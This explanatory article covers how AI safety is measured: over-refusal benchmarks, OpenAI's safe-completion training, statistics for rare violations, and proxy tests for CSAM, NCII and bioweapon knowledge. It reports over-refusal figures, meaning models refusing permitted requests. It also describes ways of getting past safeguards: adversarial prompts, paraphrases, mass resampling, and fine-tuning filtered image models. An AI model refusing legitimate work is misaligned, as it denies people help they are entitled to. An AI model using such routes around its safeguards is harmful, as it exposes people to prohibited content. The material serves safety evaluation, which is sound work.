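Researchers began measuring over-refusal systematically after early safety training made some models refuse harmless questions that contained alarming words. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) contains 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. SORRY-Bench (Xie, Qi et al., 2024) concentrates on prohibited requests, spread evenly over 44 categories so that a model cannot earn a high score by handling a few common topics well. It also rewords the requests in other styles and languages. SORRY-Bench gives a more detailed picture of violations than XSTest but does not measure over-refusal.

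Fixed test sets become less useful as models improve. OpenAI now reports a harder set drawn from real use because scores on its earlier tests were close to the maximum. It built the new set around cases its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. In February 2026, Anthropic added harder versions of its harmful and benign requests to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

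Selecting hard cases can greatly exaggerate the difference between two models. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of adversarial prompts that other models had written to defeat GPT models. On severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3% of the attacks and the newer GPT-6 Astra resisted 98.2%. On OpenAI's separate biology refusal test, the two models gave safe replies to 94.3% and 99.8% of severe requests. OpenAI expected the older model to do badly on the adversarial set because the prompts were designed to break earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to resist one attacker.

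Anthropic publishes harmless response rates and over-refusal rates for the same 16 policy areas, which makes its 2026 figures easier to interpret. The violation rate in the table is 100% minus the harmless response rate. "API" means the programming interface without a system prompt, and "website" means claude.ai with its system prompt.

| Model | Violations, API | Over-refusals, API | Violations, website | Over-refusals, website |
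|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% | 1.21% | 0.55% |

All four models produce fewer violations on the website but refuse more permitted requests there. The safety instructions in the system prompt are the most likely cause, although the website figures for Opus 5 also include only runs in which the model reasoned before answering. A developer can therefore adjust this trade-off through the system prompt, without retraining the model. On the website, Sonnet 5 has the lowest violation rate and the highest over-refusal rate, so it would rank first on violations alone and last on over-refusals alone.

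These averages also don't show what the failures were. Anthropic attributes most of Opus 5's shortfall on the API to replies about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave more practical detail than was needed to reduce harm. Such replies are real failures, but they are very different from weapons instructions.

An average across many fields may not hold in a particular one, as OpenAI's figures show. OpenAI claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors without being less helpful on legitimate ones. In biology, however, Astra refused 2.2% of benign requests, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.1%, while unsafe replies to dual-use requests fell from 8.9% to 3.0%. Most developers would probably accept the extra refusals in exchange for fewer unsafe replies.

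### Safe completions

In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues described how OpenAI had changed its safety training for GPT-5. OpenAI had previously trained models to judge a request and then either answer it or refuse. Yuan and colleagues argue that this made models too sensitive to wording. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when a user asked in neutral technical language for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It refused when the user asked the same question more bluntly, although the information would have been equally dangerous.

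The new method, called safe completion, judges the reply. A model can answer directly, give general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, or refuse with an explanation and a suggestion of something else. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, each reply receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

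*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply can score high on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. Suppose that a detailed bomb recipe scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests a lawful alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to avoid the violation and then to be as useful as it can.

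OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The policy now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not a practical guide. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse even information that the policy otherwise allows. A grader therefore needs to see the request as well as the reply, because the same overview can be acceptable in one conversation and violate the policy in another.

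Counting refusals misjudges a model trained in this way. Model B in the worked example refused only 75% of the prohibited requests, so treating every other reply as a violation would give a rate of 25%. The actual rate was 5%, because most of those replies were safe alternatives. First-word scoring can also misjudge a reply. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics question opens with an apology, then suggests safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. Those suggestions are harmless, but a test that stopped at the apology would have missed dangerous details there too.

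SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, ran the BioTIER prompts on GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, and OpenAI reports that the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The other 17.1% were not necessarily violations. BioTIER counts a reply with no substantive answer as a refusal, but SecureBio noted when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol that the remaining replies varied considerably in risk. OpenAI's own biology test, which used different prompts and no production safeguards, labelled 0.2% of Astra's replies to severe requests and 3.0% of its replies to dual-use requests as unsafe. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but treating every non-refusal as dangerous would make Astra look much less safe in SecureBio's test.

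OpenAI now uses the safe completion rate as its main measure for general safety tests. This is the share of cases in which neither the model's reply nor its actions break the policy. A bare refusal also counts as safe, so testers need a second measure for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues rated the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full, clear answer). They left out unsafe replies so that a model could not earn points for giving dangerous help.

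"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" compares GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But it was also a newer and more capable model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safe-completion training. The paper's controlled experiment is better evidence because it used two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained for safe completion was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe replies to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness.

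Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automated grader. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. OpenAI designed both models and both evaluations, so an independent replication would be valuable.

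GPT-5 Thinking's failures were also milder than o3's. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of the GPT-5 Thinking replies that the grader labelled unsafe carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A slightly too detailed overview and a working protocol each count as one violation, so a tester should report severity alongside the violation rate.

This progress makes it harder to limit prohibited output during testing. A grader often has to read the whole reply to tell a safe completion from partial help, because the forbidden detail may appear near the end. Early stopping is therefore least reliable on the models that developers are now training. Some researchers want to keep a firm refusal and improve what follows it. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, presents a method that preserves the boundary between refusing and answering but steers the reply towards explanation and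 constructive alternatives. A grader would still have to read the whole reply, since the explanation could reveal too much.

### Single requests and real misuse

Most of the figures above come from single requests, but a person who wants prohibited content can try again, change the subject or reveal their purpose gradually. The Tech Coalition warns that tests using only static prompts may miss emerging threats, and recommends also testing multi-step interactions.

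Anthropic tests its models on both single requests and longer conversations. For the conversations, its policy experts describe a simulated user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's messages. A grader decides whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. On child safety, Claude Opus 5 gave harmless replies to 100% of single harmful requests, but behaved appropriately in 86% of conversations on the API and 99% on the website.

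A conversation could fall outside the 86% without producing CSAM, or even illegal text. In one case that Anthropic describes, the simulated user asked for research on how abusers groom children, and the model gave detailed findings in the context of prevention. The information was generally available, but Anthropic thought the model should have been more cautious while the user's purpose was unclear. The model refused once later messages made a bad purpose increasingly apparent. A single-request test would have missed both the excessive detail and the later refusal.

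In some conversations, no single message would work as a test prompt because the danger becomes clear only from the whole exchange. OpenAI tests models on conversations of this kind about self-harm and violence. It also tests models that can act through other software, where a refusal at the end means little if the model has already carried out the harmful task. In either kind of test, the tester can limit the prohibited output by ending the run at the first clear violation, but then won't learn whether the model would have corrected itself.

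## Deciding how many attempts to make

A tester who makes more attempts can measure the violation rate more precisely, but each violation creates more prohibited content. It is hard to gain precision without creating more of this content, because precision depends mainly on the number of violations in the sample. When violations are rare, the typical error of the measured rate, as a share of the rate itself, is about 1/√k, where k is the number of violations. With four violations, the error is about 50%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 100 violations, however rare they are. According to *SCARCE* (2026), which presents a method for estimating rare failures, a 10% error requires about 10 million attempts when the rate is 1 in 100,000, which would produce about 100 violations.

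Small tests can mislead. In the earlier example with two invented models, Model A had 4 violations in 200 attempts and Model B had 10. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, is about 0.5% to 5% for Model A and about 2.4% to 9% for Model B. Chance could explain why Model A looks safer.

### When no attempt produces a violation

A test run without violations does not show that the violation rate is zero. Claude Opus 5's perfect score on single child-safety requests, for example, is consistent with some failures in wider use. The more requests Anthropic sent, the fewer failures the score is consistent with.

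Suppose that each attempt has the same probability *p* of producing a violation and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts produce no violations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper bound, the tester works out which rate would make a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the tester can calculate the success rate at which such a run would have a 5% chance of occurring. Any higher rate would make the run even less likely, so the tester can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. For 300 attempts, the exact bound is 0.99% and the approximation gives 1%.

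The table compares this bound with what would happen if the true rate were 0.1%.

| Attempts | Upper bound after a clean run | Chance of at least one violation at a true rate of 0.1% | Expected violations at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Almost 100% | 10 |

A model that produces a violation in 0.1% of attempts has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of producing none in 1,000 attempts. In a 300-attempt test, that chance rises to about 74%, yet the same model would produce about 1,000 violations in a million similar requests.

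Requiring zero violations is also stricter than the bound suggests. To have a 95% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a violation, a model would need a true violation rate of about 0.0017%, almost 60 times lower than the 0.1% that the test is meant to establish. A tester can decide in advance to allow one violation, but this raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would take about 4,700 attempts.

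The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. If the tester wrote 3,000 blunt requests, a clean run would be little evidence about subtle ones. The bound also assumes that the grader recognises every violation. A later section explains how to correct for grader error.

### Repeating the same prompt

Testers often send each prompt several times, which breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. A prompt that has produced one violation is more likely than the average prompt to produce another, so a second reply to the same prompt adds less information than a reply to a new one.

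The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures the strength of this effect. It is 0 if every prompt carries the same risk and 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. With *m* samples of each prompt, the tester divides the total number of samples by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts 10 times each and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 270 independent attempts. If none of the samples is a violation, the upper bound is roughly 1.1%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent attempts would give.

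Taking 100 samples of each prompt would barely help, because the design effect would rise to 30.7 and the 10,000 samples would be worth only about 326 independent attempts. The tester would create ten times as much prohibited content, on average, but gain the equivalent of only 56 more independent attempts. No amount of repetition could make these 100 prompts worth more than 333 independent attempts, so new prompts are a much better use of the same budget. A run with no violations gives no information about ρ, so the tester has to estimate it from an earlier model or from a category where violations are harmless.

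Prompts with the same meaning can differ enormously in risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. They estimated that the Phi-4 model had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance for one paraphrase of it.

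Repetition is still the right design for finding out what a persistent user could obtain by resending the same request. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five downloadable models, without using any technique to bypass their safeguards. With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 replies per request, it answered 74% harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

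These figures depend on an automated judge. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 acceptable replies, 63% of requests would show at least one false violation after 10,000 samples, even if the model were perfectly safe. Olmo's figure was much lower, so the judge probably wrongly flagged replies less often than this, at least for Olmo, but false alarms could still account for part of the increase.

### Stopping at a set number of violations

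A tester can cap the amount of prohibited content produced by deciding in advance to stop after *r* violations instead of after a fixed number of attempts. The rarer violations are, the more attempts, *N*, the test tends to take, so *N* can be used to estimate the violation rate.

Dividing *r* by *N* would overestimate the rate on average, since the test always ends on a violation. An estimator devised by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane corrects for this by leaving out the final attempt:

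estimated rate = (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1)

Suppose the tester stops at the fifth violation, which comes on attempt 801. The estimate is 4/800, or 0.5%, whereas dividing 5 by 801 would have given 0.62%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.3%. This is imprecise, but the tester has created only five violating outputs. Stopping at 100 violations would reduce the typical error to about 10% of the true rate, but would produce 20 times as much prohibited content. The choice of *r* therefore determines both the precision and the amount of prohibited content before the test begins.

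The tester should also set a maximum number of attempts, because a very safe model might never produce five violations. If the test reaches that maximum first, Haldane's estimator no longer applies, and the tester instead reports an upper bound on the violation rate, calculated for a fixed number of attempts. Stopping at five violations also depends on grading replies quickly. A tester who sends 500 requests at once may get more than five violations before anyone has labelled the first reply, and violations that the grader misses don't count towards the five.

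A single violation is enough if the question is whether the model can produce the content at all, or if the developer has decided that any violation will block release. Once the tester has confirmed the violation, further attempts cannot change the answer and would only create more material. However, one violation is a poor guide to the rate. If the first comes on attempt 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 9%, and Haldane's estimator gives zero whenever testing stops at the first violation (*r* = 1). For CSAM, even stopping at one violation does not make an unauthorised test lawful.

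### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Researchers have also tried to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary sampling to detect. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of the problem, which they called low probability estimation. They picked a target token and estimated how often a model would rank it as the most likely next token after random input of a certain kind, such as Spanish words or fragments of code. These probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

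To establish the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through three tiny models, with one, two and four layers. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never have found a target.

Two of their four methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the target appear more often, then reduces the weight of each success to compensate. If the altered distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, a success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success.

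The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which works without finding any successes. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimated how likely more extreme activity would be. In the better version, they split each of *n* records into two parts and combined every first part with every second part to make *n*² synthetic records. They then counted how many would have produced the target.

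Importance sampling was more accurate, while the simpler form of extrapolation barely beat a constant guess. This is a problem for testers of prohibited content, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. The experiment was also very different from a real safety test. Its inputs were random strings of independent tokens, and each failure was a single token, which Wu and Hilton acknowledge a developer could easily filter out.

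*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up on the same models, breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier steps. For example, three successive steps with a probability of 1 in 100 each give an overall probability of 1 in a million. The method also works on internal activity and was less biased than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation, which tended to overestimate. But the extrapolation did better under scoring that heavily penalised underestimates, which a cautious safety tester might prefer. Parulekar and Liu still used single target tokens and models of at most four layers, and they do not present their method as a way to certify safety.

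### Forecasting from output probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured how likely each prompt was to make Anthropic's Claude models produce a prohibited output. They then used the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

Let *p*(*n*) be the probability that only 1 in *n* prompts exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, among the riskiest prompts, the following relationship was close to a straight line:

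−ln(−ln *p*(*n*)) = *a* + *b* ln *n*

They fitted *a* and *b* to the ten riskiest prompts and extended the line. For example, suppose that *p*(*n*) is 10⁻⁶ for 1 prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for 1 in 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts the same proportional fall with each further tenfold increase in *n*, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, although no prompt in the small test came close to that.

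For their main tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They wrote a short target text containing harmful information about each substance and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. As in first-word scoring, they multiplied token probabilities and did not generate a reply.

Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler statistical model was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. A developer could use the forecasts as a warning of a hidden problem, but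 they are too rough to establish a precise violation rate.

The need for a target text is a serious limitation. A model can express the same dangerous information in many ways, and the calculation counts only one of them. The tester must also write or obtain the text, which may be dangerous or illegal to possess. Testing an image generator this way would require the prohibited image itself.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test without a fixed text. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword associated with useful instructions. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. But the test required at least a million replies, any of which could contain prohibited content, and a keyword does not prove that the instructions would work.

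Both versions assume that future users will send the same kinds of prompts as the tester, so a new form of attack could make the forecast far too low. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the initial test, but a popular product may receive billions of requests a day.

### Newer methods without a target text

Angell and colleagues use a judge that labels complete replies as harmful or acceptable, so they don't need a target text. They use importance sampling, drawing replies from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweighting them to estimate the original model's rate. This matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

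The method needs fewer replies, but it can produce more prohibited content. Ordinary sampling at that rate would produce about one violation in 10,000 replies, while the altered model would produce 250 if half of its 500 replies were harmful. The method also requires access to the model's weights. The evidence for its lowest estimates is weak, because Angell and colleagues checked them against only 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, too few to verify a probability of one in a million.

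Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events with known probabilities. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, using a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, so it doesn't need a target text or examples of the failure. On a set of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. They used two fairly small language models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters.

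The main statistical danger is that the altered copy may learn only a few ways of failing. Its outputs could then look consistent even though the tester has missed other ways and underestimated the failure rate. Yang and colleagues adjust the training to discourage this but cannot guarantee that the copy covers every way of failing. The approach also deliberately makes failures more frequent, so it suits failures whose outputs are harmless to create.

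## Testing lawful stand-ins for the prohibited content

A lawful stand-in, which researchers often call a proxy, removes much of the conflict between measuring precisely and avoiding harm, because a tester who needs 10,000 attempts can make them all without creating anything illegal. The difficulty is justifying conclusions about the real content from results on the proxy.

### Three kinds of stand-in

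A component test splits the prohibited content into parts that are lawful on their own and checks whether the model can produce each one. Creţu and colleagues, for example, split the US definition of CSAM into a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A tester could ask an image model for children in everyday scenes and, in separate prompts, for nude adults, since images of nude adults are lawful in many countries. A model asked for a young adult might draw someone who looks like a child. Asking for middle-aged or elderly people reduces that risk.

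This kind of test is most informative when the model cannot draw one of the components. The developers of GLIDE, an early image model, removed pictures of people from its training data and then could not get it to draw a person. Such a model is very unlikely to produce CSAM from a prompt, but it is also far less useful than ordinary image generators. If a model can draw both components, the tester still doesn't know whether it can combine them.

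An analogue test keeps one component of the prohibited content and replaces the other with something harmless. Creţu and colleagues kept the child and replaced nudity with glasses because, like nudity, glasses can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see that person as a child. The tester should keep whichever component the safeguard acts on. Creţu's group was studying the removal of children from training data, so the analogue had to include a child.

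A knowledge test contains questions that a person would need to be able to answer to carry out a dangerous task, but no requests for the procedure. It is suitable for weapons, where the danger is what a model can explain, but of little use for CSAM or NCII, where the danger is the picture itself.

### How an image model combines concepts

Component and analogue tests both depend on image models being able to draw combinations that were not in their training data. The model converts a prompt into numbers, which guide the network that turns random noise into a picture. During training, the network learns how each word in a caption tends to change the image. A model trained on pictures of dogs and pictures of people in hats can therefore usually draw a dog in a hat, even if no training picture showed one.

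Removing CSAM from the training data is not enough, because a model that has learned to draw children and, separately, adult sexual content may be able to combine them. Child-safety organisations have therefore recommended removing pictures of children from any training set that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

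Mai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Okawa and colleagues, who found that a model's ability to combine concepts depends on the product of its separate abilities. If a model draws each of two concepts correctly half the time, and the two are independent, it will draw both correctly only 25% of the time. If it improves to 90% on each, the combined rate rises to 81%. A model can therefore seem almost unable to produce a combination, then do so reliably after a fairly ordinary improvement in the separate abilities.

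In benchmarks that Mai and colleagues review, image quality fell as prompts included more concepts, and results varied with the phrasing. A few failed prompts are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot combine given concepts.

### Measuring security as a game

To measure how well a model resists misuse, Creţu and colleagues defined its security as a game that an adversary plays against the developer:

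1. The adversary adapts the model or leaves it unchanged.
2. The adversary chooses a prompt and some random starting noise.
3. The model generates an image.
4. A judge decides whether the image has the properties the adversary wanted. If it does, the adversary wins.

Let *r* be the chance of winning with one image. The difficulty, *Q*, is the smallest number of independent attempts that gives the adversary a 95% chance of at least one win:

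*Q* = the smallest *n* for which 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* ≥ 0.95

This is the same calculation that gives the upper bound for a clean run, but from the adversary's perspective. If one image in ten succeeds, *Q* is 29.

The adversary's total time is the time needed to adapt the model plus *Q* times the time needed to generate and judge an image. A developer could call the model secure against a given strategy if this total exceeds a chosen limit, such as 20 years. At 10 seconds an image, an adversary could make about 63 million attempts in 20 years, so the success rate would have to be below about 1 in 21 million. A downloadable model would have to resist adaptation for about 20 years, because an adversary who can adapt it quickly may then need only a few prompts.

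A tester can use the game to show that a safeguard is weak much more easily than to show that it is strong. One working strategy that takes little effort is enough to show weakness, but showing strength would require trying every prompt, starting noise and adaptation, which is impossible.

### Finding the children in the training data

To remove pictures of children, a developer first has to find them. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automated methods for doing this, counting any depiction of a person under 18, including drawings and pictures of only part of the body. They tested the methods on samples of about 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M and 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, two collections of captioned web images.

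The table gives the results for five of the methods. The true positive rate is the share of pictures of children that a method flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of other pictures that it flagged.

| Method | CC3M, true positives | CC3M, false positives | LAION-Face, true positives | LAION-Face, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search captions for "child" or "children" | 10.6% | 0.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
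| Search captions for 211 related words | 39.5% | 3.6% | 28.3% | 2.7% |
| Language model reads the caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Vision model looks at the picture | 87.9% | 10.9% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Vision model sees picture and caption, plus a search for 556 words | 93.9% | 35.0% | 87.3% | 18.1% |

Captions alone miss many children because people often don't mention them. Checking captions as well as pictures finds more children but also produces many more false alarms. The combined method flags a picture if either the vision model or the word search detects a child. The word search also matches terms inside longer words, so it flags "celebration", which contains "brat".

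A commercial image-analysis service combined with a language model achieved the best result on LAION-Face, 92.4% with 13.3% false positives. Using that pair on the whole collection would have cost about $23,400 and taken an estimated 11,920 days. Creţu and colleagues instead filtered both collections with the method in the last row of the table.

The filter removed about 27% of the images in each collection, but an estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M (about 0.6% of the remaining images) and 519,000 in LAION-Face (about 2%). Developers train commercial models on billions of images, so the same error rates would leave millions of pictures of children in the training data.

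### How much effort the filter added

Creţu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections, keeping everything else the same. They tested the models with a fixed set of prompts and with an automated search for more effective ones. Paid raters rated how confident they were that each image showed a child wearing glasses, and an image counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

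With the fixed prompts, *Q* was 12 for the filtered CC3M model, meaning that between 22% and 24% of images succeeded, and 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model. The automated search reduced *Q* to 9 and 7, respectively. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, estimates the added effort at no more than about 10 prompts, which would take a few minutes.

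After further training on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered and unfiltered models differed by only one prompt for CC3M and by none for LAION-Face.

Filtering had a larger effect on how old the children looked. Raters put their average age at about 15 in images from the filtered models and about 7½ in images from the unfiltered ones. Further training reduced the difference to roughly three years, after allowing for image style and quality. Whether the filter worked therefore depends partly on what the judge counts as a win. The filter achieved very little if any person under 18 counts, but it made the task harder if only a young child does, though *Q* does not measure by how much.

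In a separate experiment, Creţu and colleagues adapted the models to reproduce particular children, using public photographs of three child actors who had become famous after the training data was collected. Filtering made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the experiment produced only 10 images per child from each model and relied on five internal raters. The experiment also shows that a harmless analogue can affect real people. The researchers did not publish the images and planned to delete the adapted models, but they later questioned whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead. They wrote that ideally they would have sought consent from each child and parent.

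Better detection might make it much harder to get prohibited content by prompting a model, but it would not stop someone from training the model further to produce it. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released in November 2022, after the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they trained the model further on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. Because the model might have recognised the Spanish word for kitten in the name, they repeated the experiment with the name's letters shuffled, and 85 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses.

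Filtering also affected permitted images. The prompt "mother" produced older-looking women, and the filtered LAION-Face model was worse at generating playgrounds. A developer who used the filter would therefore get a somewhat worse model, and would also have to find the images of children in the training data.

### Testing dangerous knowledge

A knowledge test usually consists of multiple-choice questions. The model answers each one with a letter, so it writes no instructions even if it gets every question right. For example, it might read a description of a contaminated cell culture and choose which of four mistakes probably caused the contamination. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus would need to know the answer, as would a biologist working on many legitimate projects.

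The best-known early set is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The question writers avoided the most hazardous information and asked about knowledge that leads up to or is closely related to that information. This allowed them to publish the questions, but a model could do well on WMDP without knowing the most dangerous details.

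Guessing inflates the scores. With four options, a model that knows nothing will get about 25% right. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of *s* means it knows about (*s* − 0.25)/0.75 of the answers, so a model that scores 70% knows about 60%. Real models also eliminate implausible options, so even the corrected figure can be too high.

The Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues in 2025, is harder to pass by guessing and closer to laboratory work. Its 322 questions concern practical problems in virology, and many include an image. To get credit, the model must select all the correct statements in a list and no others. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with access to the internet.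 OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

o3 had already passed the expert average, and a model released in 2026 could score higher still. But it matters more whether a model that answers such questions can help someone do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 novices. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet.

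Four people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The models were from the same period as o3, so high scores on knowledge tests did not translate into a large advantage for beginners.

However, so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with a language model to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would almost double the internet group's success rate. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. For example, 69% of the language-model group completed the cell culture task, compared with 55% of the internet group.

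The most likely explanation is that novices lack more than knowledge. They also need steady hands, practice and enough understanding to notice a problem and describe it to the model. Trained biologists already have these, so the same model might help them more, or with different steps. Hong and colleagues did not test that, and their result is weak evidence about newer models.

A low knowledge score is therefore more informative than a high one. If a model cannot recognise the right answer to a laboratory problem, and the tester has checked that it was not refusing to answer, it is unlikely to guide anyone through that problem. A high score shows that the model could be dangerous, but not how much practical help it would give.

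### Testing for intimate images without a victim

A test for NCII has to involve intimate images, but the tester can use photographs of consenting adults or pictures of people who do not exist instead of images of victims. A volunteer's consent should cover the creation of the intimate images, everyone who will see them and every company that will receive them. Volunteers should also be able to withdraw their consent, which is difficult once an image is on someone else's server.

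In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested 155 phone apps that put one person's face on another person's body. They found 420 apps in the Apple and Google stores and excluded those that did not work or did not let the user supply both pictures. In each test they uploaded AI-generated pictures of a fictitious clothed person and a fictitious nude body, then recorded whether the app combined them.

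The researchers used four pairs of pictures, showing a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin. When an app gave an unexplained error, they tried again with two clothed pictures. If that swap worked, they concluded that the app had blocked the nudity. If it also failed, they treated the app as broken and excluded it. Without this check, they would have counted some broken apps as safe.

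The results were poor:

- 109 apps (70%) accepted all four nude pairs.
- 16 apps (10%) accepted some pairs and blocked others.
- 30 apps (19%) blocked all four.

Mai and colleagues correctly summarise this as 70% of services complying and 30% having some kind of guardrail, but more than a third of the apps with a guardrail let at least one nude image through.

The choice of fictitious people affected the results considerably. Half of the 16 partly safe apps failed only on people with dark skin. If Daffalla and colleagues had used only the light-skinned woman, 12 of the 16 would have appeared completely safe. Even four pairs are a small test, because if a filter works at random and each attempt is independent, four blocked attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%.

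No app's store description mentioned making nude images, and the researchers found no significant link between an app's safety and its popularity or terms of service. An app store therefore could not have identified the unsafe apps from their descriptions or terms of service. Some apps warned users not to upload explicit pictures but completed the swap anyway.

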